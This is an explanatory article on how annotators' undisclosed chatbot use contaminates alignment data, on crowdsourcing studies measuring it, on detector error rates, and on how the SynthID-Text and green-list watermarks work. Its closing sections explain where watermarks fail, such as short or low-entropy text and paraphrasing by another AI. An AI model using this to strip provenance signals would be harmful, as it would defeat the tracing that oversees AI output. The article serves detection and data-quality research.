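# Watermarks, AI-text detectors and the human data used to align language models

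## Where AI-written text enters alignment data, and how it might be caught

A large language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This alone does not make it good at following instructions, and it may make up facts, write abuse or miss the point of a request. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers that people write and people's judgements of the model's own answers. They also rely on people to test the result. *Alignment data* means all of this human material, whether it is used for training or testing. The annotators who supply it range from crowd workers, whom researchers hire through open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, to scientists and programmers recruited by specialised vendors.

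Undisclosed model use occurs when an annotator gives a task to a chatbot and submits its output as their own work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs over it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model output in their data, though this doesn't show how many submissions were AI-written. The rate was higher (60%) among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, which suggests that some of the others missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI on the survey itself, which had not prohibited it.

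### What annotators hand in

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still a good public example of how developers use this material. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step process, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI began by collecting demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and asked them to write the answers a good assistant would give. The company then trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For the earliest versions, the contractors also wrote prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions of the right kind. Annotators doing this work write whole paragraphs, all of which a chatbot can produce.

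Demonstrations are also the data in which models have most replaced human writers. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Developers openly use models to generate most of these answers. A developer who still pays people to write them presumably wants answers to the exceptions, where a pasted chatbot answer is least useful.

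In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts in all. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 records of one answer beating another, known as preference data. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and this is much of the method's appeal. An annotator who compares answers may therefore produce no text, only an order or a click.

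Many projects ask for some words as well. The chip company NVIDIA has published two large datasets that show the range:

- For the first, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe, annotators placed each pair of answers on a six-step scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, or rejected both. They then justified the choice in 10 to 50 words.
- For the second, the subject of Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, annotators wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words, each opening with a set phrase about how helpful the answer was. A separate group rewrote the answers in the light of the critiques.

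OpenAI's current work looks similar. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read a real ChatGPT prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies.

Annotators who compare responses and explain their choices may use a chatbot for either step. Some may let it choose the better response and then write the reason themselves, while others may make the choice and have it write the explanation. Testing the explanation for AI-written text therefore gives only indirect evidence of whether a person made the choice.

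The clicks matter because of what OpenAI did with them next. It used the preference data to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers until it reflects the odds that a person would choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that an annotator will prefer either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. In the third step, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards higher scores. The annotators' choices therefore affected the scores of answers they never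 saw, as a chatbot's choices would have if they had replaced the annotators'. Experiments are needed to determine how much contamination harms a reward model.

Honest annotators often disagree. Even after screening and training, OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so an odd choice on its own is weak evidence that the annotator consulted a chatbot.

Human evaluation involves much the same tasks but uses the results differently. To test InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors choose between its answers and those of a baseline model, rate overall quality from 1 to 7, and answer yes-or-no questions about faults such as invented facts. The main result, that people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, comes from counting such choices. Public leaderboards such as Arena collect the same kind of choice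 from visitors. If a chatbot makes the choice, the count measures the chatbot's preferences, and Lambert cites several studies in which language models preferred their own answers to those of other models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work the company gives to crowd workers. In adversarial testing, annotators write prompts meant to make the model misbehave, and another model could write these prompts too.

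Benchmarks, the standard exams for models, need questions and an answer key. The annotator writes a problem, a correct answer and often an explanation, and a chatbot can draft any of the three. Lambert counts this among the jobs that still require people, because models can do the marking cheaply but somebody has to establish the right answer. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of one data vendor, mentions domain experts who write rubrics, which are scorecards for marking answers that have no single correct form. Developers also openly use models to write rubrics, so a buyer who receives one from an expert may find it hard to tell whether a model wrote it.

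### Model-written text that belongs in the data

Much of a typical preference record is AI-written by design. The answers compared in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, came from 17 models. Lambert explains that developers usually want answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in phrasing and preferences about one model family's answers are a less reliable guide to another's. A checker who ran a detector over the whole record would therefore get alarms almost everywhere. The checker has to test only what the annotator typed, and even that may include AI-written text, since a careful critique may quote the answer it criticises.

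Edited answers are even harder to check. The original answers in NVIDIA's editing data averaged about 1,640 characters and the edited versions about 1,810, and Wang and colleagues note that the human editors kept most of the original wording. An honest editor's work would therefore also test positive for AI-written text.

Some developers also openly use AI models instead of human judges. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public preference datasets. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model chooses between answers based on written principles. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one AI judgment costs less than a cent.

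Developers who accept AI judgments at a cent apiece still have reasons to object when an annotator passes them off as human. They have paid at least a hundred times too much. They also lose control, because a developer who sets up an AI judge picks the model, writes its instructions and can check how it tends to judge, while an annotator may have used any free chatbot with any prompt. Finally, by Lambert's rule of thumb, human preferences are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI preferences are consistent and share the same biases. Developers can allow for that difference if they know which records are which, but undisclosed model use hides this from them. NVIDIA evidently thought the distinction worth keeping, because it encouraged its annotators to search the internet but forbade them to use language models.

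Open assistance, where the annotator sees a model's suggestion and may overrule it, falls between these cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and the labels moved towards the model's own even though a person had approved each one. When the researchers graded models against those labels, F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, rose sharply, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

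Researchers disagree about when crowd workers' use of language models becomes a problem. Of the 120 who answered a question about this from Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 said crowd workers should never use one, while 61 named situations in which some use would be acceptable, most often polishing grammar. Nobody can count a detector's errors without first defining "AI-written". One project may forbid non-native speakers from using a chatbot to phrase their own opinions in English while another welcomes it, and the wording will look the same in both.

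### The signals a checker can use

A provenance signal is any evidence of where a text came from. The main kinds work on different material:

- A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's choice of words and that a holder of the secret key can test for. Google's SynthID-Text is an example.
- A style classifier estimates from the wording alone, with no key, whether a model wrote the text.
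- Typing records show how the text came to be on the page: keystrokes, pauses, pasted blocks, time taken.
- A planted phrase is an instruction hidden in the task, which a person will not notice but a chatbot may obey, leaving a telltale word in its output.

In practice, researchers mostly identify AI-written text by its style and by how quickly the work was done. Of the 44 surveyed researchers who had seen model output, 28 cited an AI-like style, 28 cited suspiciously fast work, and nine had learned of it from the workers themselves. Only five had used an automated detector.

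Most of these tools can't check bare ratings and clicks. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that existing detectors mainly look for differences in writing style, which labels don't have. Comparing annotators with one another is the obvious alternative, but it can make the problem worse. NVIDIA collected three to five judgments on each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed best. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but two annotators who had consulted the same chatbot would tend to agree, so the filter could favour them over an annotator who disagreed without using one.

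### Reading a test's error rates

Suppose a checker does have text to test. Two numbers describe the test itself. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A third number, prevalence, describes the pile: the share of submissions that are AI-written before any filtering. Together they fix the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written:

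precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If 30% of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will flag 2,400 of the 3,000 AI-written texts and 70 of the 7,000 human ones. Its precision is therefore about 97%. Removing the flagged texts leaves 7,530, of which 600, or about 8%, are still AI-written.

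If the share of AI-written texts falls to 2%, the same test flags 160 AI-written texts and 98 human ones, so only about 62% of its flags are correct.

| Prevalence | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | AI-written share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 98.8% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 70 | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 89.9% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 62.0% | 0.4% |

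The last two columns show that when cheating is common, nearly every accusation is correct, but the filtered data still contains a lot of AI-written text. When cheating is rare, the data was nearly clean before filtering, and a large share of the accusations fall on honest people. Those accusations have consequences. Of the 44 researchers who found model output, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. The risk of a false accusation also grows with each text a person submits. If errors are independent, an honest annotator who submits 50 texts to a test with a 1% false positive rate has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag, so a rule that dismisses people on a single flag would be hard to defend.

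Watermark detection also depends on coverage, the share of AI-written submissions that carry a mark the checker can test for. If annotators use a mixture of chatbots and only a quarter of their AI text carries such a mark, a test that catches 80% of marked text detects only 20% of all AI text. In the example with 30% prevalence, it would find 600 of the 3,000 AI-written submissions and leave the remaining data about 26% AI-written.

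Nobody hands the checker the prevalence, but the formula can run backwards. The share of texts that a test flags equals prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate, so

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first example, the test flags 24.7% of submissions, and the calculation gives an estimate of 30%. When few submissions are flagged, the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. In the second example, where 2.58% are flagged, the estimate is 2% if the false positive rate is 1%, but about 0.7% if the rate is actually 2%.

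## Crowd workers who used language models: the summarization experiments on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West published *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, an early and much-cited attempt to measure how common language model use was among crowd workers. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research and estimated that 33–46% of the summaries came from a language model. Lin's 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Recent Prolific studies that tracked workers' behaviour instead of judging their prose found lower rates, between 1% and 9%, mostly for other kinds of work.

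### The Mechanical Turk experiment

The three researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL, adapted their task from a 2019 study of how information degrades as people pass it on, in which crowd workers shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* over several rounds. The 2023 version used only one round. Each worker read an abstract of about 400 words and earned one dollar for a summary of at least 100 words, a task the researchers estimated at four minutes. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

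The researchers chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and because studying how people lose information requires summaries written by people. They also had 128 good summaries from the 2019 study, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers used those old summaries to train their own classifier because general detectors did badly. GPTZero, a commercial style classifier, recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. They built their classifier from e5-base, a small pretrained language model. The human examples were the 128 old summaries and the 16 original abstracts. For the AI examples, they had ChatGPT write 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all, using the task's instructions as the prompt. Workers often copied those instructions, according to keystroke logs, presumably to use them as a prompt too.

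The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on summaries of 12 abstracts and tested it on summaries of the other four, so it could not rely on having seen the subject before. Accuracy was still 97%.

A general-purpose detector has to separate human from AI writing across every subject, length and genre. Here the human and AI summaries had nearly the same subject, length and instructions, so the detector mostly had to learn how ChatGPT summarises a medical abstract. Veselovsky and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to ChatGPT writing these summaries in much the same way each time, a pattern that even a small model could learn to recognise from a few hundred examples.

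The 99% was measured under favourable conditions, though. The AI texts in the test came from the same model and prompt as those in training, and nobody had edited them. The detector could easily have missed a worker who used another chatbot, asked for a plainer style or rewrote half the output. The comparison with GPTZero is also imprecise, since six detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. And the method needs answers to the same task from before late 2022, which people commissioning new alignment data will rarely have.

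For each of the 46 new summaries, the classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had written it. The probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published range of 33–46% therefore comes from using two thresholds and does not include the margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals are 31–61% for the 50% threshold and 20–45% for the 98% threshold.

The researchers checked the classifier against the keystroke logs, which it did not use. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. They had typed the other five entirely, and at the strict threshold the classifier labelled all five human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of human texts would still label all five correctly about 8% of the time.

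Pasting alone is weak evidence that a worker used a language model, because many workers had pasted sentences from the abstract. So the researchers measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its source. In 13 summaries, that stretch was less than a tenth of the length of the abstract, which suggests that most of the text came from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of these. The other three may be chatbot text that it missed, or summaries that workers wrote in a separate editor.

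These findings all come from 44 people doing one task, chosen partly because chatbots can do it well. The researchers acknowledged this and were unsure how far the result would apply to tasks that models do poorly. They suspected that any writing task whose instructions can be used as a prompt would have the same problem, and many of the critiques and explanations in alignment data come from such tasks.

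### Correcting the count for the classifier's errors

On 3 July 2023, a larger team that included two Prolific employees repeated the task on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025) describes the experiment. The team asked 168 workers for a summary (the published version gives 161) and told them nothing about language models. They also retrained the classifier on a broader set of examples, which included 724 human summaries from 2019 and 1,440 summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models wrote half of their summaries from a one-line request instead of the full instructions.

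The classifier flagged 33.3% of the new summaries. The team estimated the classifier's error rates on its training data and corrected this raw rate with the formula at the end of the previous section, which gave 35.4%. If false positives were close to zero, the correction implies a detection rate of about 94%, because 33.3 / 0.94 ≈ 35.4. Dividing by a number below 1 also widens the confidence interval, which went from 26–40% to 28–43%.

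The team also tried a method without a threshold. It rescaled the classifier's probabilities to better match how often the classifier was right, then averaged them over all the summaries. A text with a 60% probability therefore added 0.6 to the count, instead of one or zero. The average was 35.2%. As a cross-check, the team ran the summaries through GPTZero, which flagged 28.5% of them.

The three estimates from the team's own classifier agree closely, but they all depend on how it performed on the researchers' examples, and real workers may have behaved differently. One sign of this is that the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries whose writers had not pasted text, compared with 55% of those whose writers had. The writers of that 9% may have retyped a chatbot's answer. But if they were all honest, the false positive rate on 2023 workers was 9%, and the corrected prevalence drops to about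 29%. The estimate would change more if workers had edited the chatbot's text enough to lower the detection rate to 70%. With hardly any false positives, prevalence would then have been about 48%. "Around a third" is a fair summary of the experiment, but it is more uncertain than the confidence intervals suggest.

### Asking workers to abstain and making it harder to paste

Three weeks later the team tested ways of discouraging model use. It assigned 720 Prolific workers at random to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. Some workers got the standard instructions, some got an indirect appeal to summarise the abstract in their own words, and some got a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Within each of these groups, some saw an ordinary page, some saw the abstract as an image that they could not copy as text,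 and some could not copy or paste at all. The classifier's estimates of AI-written summaries were as follows:

| | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect appeal | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct instruction | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a request not to use language models with a paste block cut estimated model use by nearly half, from 27.6% to 15.8%. People often cite this experiment as showing that either measure alone halves model use, but each alone lowered the estimate by only about an eighth, a difference that could arise by chance in groups of this size. When the researchers pooled the groups, the direct instruction, the image and the paste block each had a statistically significant effect, but the indirect appeal did not.

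After the task, the team asked workers whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On the ordinary page, 15.8% of workers given no instruction about AI said they had used it, compared with 3.0% of those told not to. The classifier's estimates for the two groups were much closer, at 27.6% and 24.0%. The instruction may have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than from using it, though a handful of people in each group account for the difference.

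Other evidence suggests that workers hide their use of language models. The team used two checks that rarely produce false positives: blank lines that ChatGPT's web page sometimes added to copied text, and finishing times too short even for someone who reads and types fast. The checks flagged 31 workers, of whom 11 admitted using a model.

Blocking paste also makes model use harder to detect, because it removes one of the better clues. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a short survey about drones and privacy that they ran on both platforms in July and August 2025. On a Mechanical Turk version with copying and pasting disabled, they judged from other signs that at least 27.5% of 51 workers had used a model. That was well below the rate on the ordinary version, but the two figures come from different methods. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an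 open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. For 13.7% there were no keystroke records, which suggests that those workers had disabled the page's scripts and could still paste. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to allow pasting and record it.

The researchers also asked 50 Prolific workers to agree not to use AI. None of them triggered the checks for AI use, compared with four of 50 workers who weren't asked. These samples are too small to show that the request worked, but making it takes almost no effort.

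### Good summaries that resembled one another

In the 2023 experiment, the AI-written summaries kept more of the key information than the human ones. The researchers had marked the terms in each abstract that identified the patients, the treatment and the outcome. Summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written kept 40.1% of these terms, and those it labelled human kept 31.2%. A buyer who checked only for quality would have had no reason to reject the AI-written summaries, and some reason to prefer them.

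The summaries flagged as AI-written were also more alike. The researchers measured the longest sequence of words that two summaries of the same abstract shared, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. By this measure, similarity was 45.6% in the AI-written group and 27.1% in the human group. The classifier may have exaggerated this gap. It had learned to flag texts that resemble typical ChatGPT output, so the texts it flagged were bound to resemble one another to some extent. But the first study had also found that ChatGPT's output lacked variety, which matters whenever a developer collects several opinions because they might differ. A later section discusses how homogeneous feedback affects training.

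*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version, reports that directly telling workers not to use AI lowered the retention of key terms by 5.8%. The preprint found a similar loss, 6.2%, among only those summaries that the classifier had labelled human, so a drop in the number of thorough ChatGPT summaries may not fully explain it. The researchers guess that the instruction made people wary of reusing phrases from the abstract. The measure counts exact terms, so a paraphrase may score lower even if it keeps all of the meaning. Even so, a project that forbids AI should probably tell its annotators that they may still quote the source.

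### What later studies counted

A survey found a similar rate. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that the survey had about 800 participants, all Prolific users. About a quarter used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often. Their most common reason was wanting help expressing their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when a task's instructions were unclear.

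This 34% is the share of people who had ever used a model for such answers, while the 33% from the summarisation task is a share of texts. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to tidy a sentence therefore counts fully towards the 34% but hardly at all towards the 33%.

The June 2026 survey by Velutharambath and colleagues measures crowd workers' use of language models less directly, since it counts researchers. Of the 44 who had seen model output in their data, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, mainly warnings and attention checks, with about ten disabling copy and paste. Researchers whose precautions worked perfectly would not be among the 44, so these figures do not show that precautions fail. Six of the 44 said they had kept AI-written answers in their data without any special treatment. Researchers bothered by the problem were probably more likely to take part, so the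 44% may be too high for the field as a whole.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in the summer of 2025, looking for pasted text or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. After checking each suspicious case by hand, they concluded that about 9% had submitted something they could not have typed, despite measures meant to deter this. Some of these participants may have had help from another person rather than a chatbot.

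Xu and Malkin got almost the same figure on Prolific, 8%, by flagging people who admitted using AI or who copied and pasted in a suspicious pattern. On Mechanical Turk the same checks flagged 41 of 49 workers, or 83.7%. These may not have been 41 separate people, because two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of people working together or of one person with many accounts. The flagged workers took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who looked only for unusually quick work would therefore have missed many of them. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, workers who admitted using AI were 22% faster.

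By 2025, the choice of platform mattered a great deal. A study of fully automated respondents, where software fills in the whole survey, found the same difference between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since they did much worse on the survey than chatbots do. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test.

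### One per cent of submissions

The most direct measurement so far is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). For the study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and submission records. The researchers matched the two by time and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge from every conversation that took place during a task whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answer. The model's judgments matched a human reader's on 88% of a sample of 100 submissions.

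Between December 2022 and February 2026, these workers made 712,930 submissions, and ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 of them, or 1%. Mistakes by the language model can't have hidden many more cases, because the workers sent ChatGPT any message during only 1.8% of the submissions. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years.

Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even very rare use would show up. A small group of 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assistance, but the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only 5–6% of their submissions.

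The 1% and the third found in the summarisation task can both be true, because the 1% covers everything people do on Prolific, including surveys made up entirely of clicks and attempts that workers abandoned. Sehgal and colleagues sorted the assisted submissions by type but not the unassisted ones, so their data don't measure how often workers use ChatGPT when asked to write a paragraph. They similarly note that assistance can be common in particular tasks and rare overall.

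The figure also leaves out some use, because about three-quarters of the workers used other chatbots too and the researchers did not collect those histories. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users presumably rely on it more than the average worker does, and the count includes help that a study may have allowed. The researchers do not know which of these effects is larger.

The study also gives reason to distrust surveys that ask people directly about AI use. In a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Others took part in a list experiment, in which each person reported how many statements on a list were true of them without saying which. The researchers compared the averages for lists with and without the statement about AI, and estimated from the difference that 14% had used it. About 63% of that sample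 used ChatGPT every week. If 68% of those had used it on a submission, as the donors had, the true figure would be at least 43%. The donors were experienced workers with unusually long records, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Researchers approved, and so paid for, 99.6% of the submissions in which workers used ChatGPT, about the same rate as for the rest. The approved submissions included all 60 in which the chat showed that the study had forbidden AI. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed kind of answer, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

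None of these studies covered the contractors who write critiques and demonstrations for AI developers, and the prevalence of language model use among them could be near either end of the range. A detector's flags would be much less reliable at the low end. With the example test from the previous section, about 98% of flags would be correct at a prevalence of one third, but fewer than half at 1%.

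Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record over many studies, because a few workers account for most of the assistance. This would lead to fewer false accusations. With the same test, and if errors are independent, about 40% of honest annotators would collect at least one flag over 50 texts, but only about 1.4% would collect three or more. However, an annotator who used a chatbot as often as the heaviest users in that study would submit only about three AI-written texts among those 50, so the test would have to catch all three for the annotator to reach three flags.

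## SynthID-Text: how the watermark in Gemini and Claude works, and on what text it fails

SynthID-Text is a text watermark from Google DeepMind that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude now uses a version of it.

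The classifier in the Mechanical Turk study needed human summaries from before ChatGPT for training. A watermark test needs no earlier answers to the same task, because whoever holds the key already knows what pattern to look for. However, the pattern exists only in the model's choice of words. A text that is short, or that left the model little choice of words, may contain too little of the pattern to detect, and annotators write a lot of text like that.

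### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

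In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. After "2 + 2 =", there is only one sensible choice. Entropy, which measures this difference, is high when many tokens have a real chance and close to zero when one is almost certain.

The watermark changes only the random draw, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* explains that the watermark in effect replaces an arbitrary seed with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the seeds and check whether the words fit them.

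### The tournament

SynthID-Text chooses each new token in four steps:

1. The software combines the secret key with the four most recent tokens to produce a seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a series of scores, each either 0 or 1. These behave like coin flips, but the same key and the same four tokens always give the same results.
3. It draws a set of candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
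4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet again in a second round, or layer, which uses the second score, and so on until one token is left.

A tournament with three layers needs eight candidates. Google's experiments generally used 30 layers, which would need more than a billion candidates, so software can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities and draw once at the end. Either way, a word that the model would never have used can't win, because it is never a candidate.

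The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. For each token, it recomputes the seed from the four tokens before it and looks up the scores of the token that actually appears. It averages these scores over the whole text. Text that a person writes without knowing the key will average about 0.5, whereas watermarked text should average more. The checker sets a threshold above 0.5 and flags text that scores higher. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more watermarked text.

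### A worked example with one layer

The effect of length and entropy is easiest to see in a tournament with one layer, where the software draws two candidates and a single match decides. Write p for the probability of each token. The chance that both draws produce the same token is Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. The winner's score is then an ordinary coin flip, with an average of 1/2. If the two tokens differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 3/4. Together:

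expected score = 1/2 × Σp² + 3/4 × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

With two equally likely words, Σp² is 1/2 and the expected score is 0.625. The detector has to distinguish this from the 0.5 expected for human text, whose average score also varies by chance. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is 0.5/√T for a text of T tokens. For 200 tokens it is about 0.035, so watermarked text would score about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5. For 20 tokens, watermarked text would score only about 1.1 standard errors above.

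If one word has a 95% chance and the other 5%, the expected score drops to 0.524. Even 200 tokens then give only about 0.7 standard errors, and it would take about 5,500 tokens to match the 3.5 of the first case. The last column below gives the approximate share of watermarked texts that a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch:

| Choice at every word | Length in tokens | Expected score | Standard errors above chance | Detection rate |
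|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, 50:50 | 200 | 0.625 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Two words, 50:50 | 20 | 0.625 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Two words, 95:5 | 200 | 0.524 | 0.7 | 5% |
| One certain word | any | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |

Real systems use many layers because each one adds evidence, though less than the one before. In the 50:50 case, the two words have different first-layer scores half the time. The word with the 1 then wins three-quarters of the matches, so the second layer has a 75:25 choice instead of an even one. Overall, the second layer's expected score is 0.609, compared with 0.625 for the first. Using both layers raises the result for 200 tokens from 3.5 to about 4.7 standard errors. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline from layer to layer occurs in all existing watermarks that stack layers without changing the model's probabilities. Adding layers therefore can't make the watermark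 detectable in a text where the model had almost no choice of words.

### Does the watermark change what the model writes?

When each match has two candidates, SynthID-Text leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over the possible seeds. Suppose "overcast" has a 70% chance and "grey" 30%. Two draws give "overcast" twice 49% of the time, "grey" twice 9% of the time and one of each 42% of the time. In the mixed pairs, each word is equally likely to have the better score, so each wins half of them. "Overcast" therefore wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as its original probability. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free.

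The property may not hold over a whole answer. If the same four tokens occur twice, they produce the same seed, so the watermark would favour the same next word again, which can make the text repetitive. Google's software therefore applies the watermark only the first time a four-token sequence appears in an answer and samples normally when the sequence recurs.

The best-known alternative is a biased watermark, which changes the model's token probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the green-list method, in which the previous token determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount, and the detector counts green tokens. A typical increase of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If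 the choice is between two equally likely words and only one is green, the watermark raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%.

This makes a strong signal. In texts of 200 tokens from a small 2022 model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found about 160 green tokens, where chance would give 100. They detected 98.4% of the texts at a threshold that would wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. But a green word can displace a better one. If the right word has a 99% chance but is red, and the only alternative is green, the right word's chance falls to about 93%. SynthID-Text can also run in a biased mode, with more than two candidates per match, but Google uses the distortion-free mode in Gemini.

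The distortion-free approach goes back to Aaronson's November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which described a watermark he was developing at OpenAI. His method gives each token a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. For example, a token with p = 0.25 and R = 0.8 scores 0.41 and is picked over one with p = 0.5 and R = 0.6, which scores 0.36. Over many seeds, each token is still picked in proportion to its probability. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, and that paraphrasing by another AI would defeat the watermark.

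With Aaronson's method, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. That would be awkward in crowd work, where many people paste in the same instructions. SynthID-Text avoids this because it draws its candidates at random, although Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark makes answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

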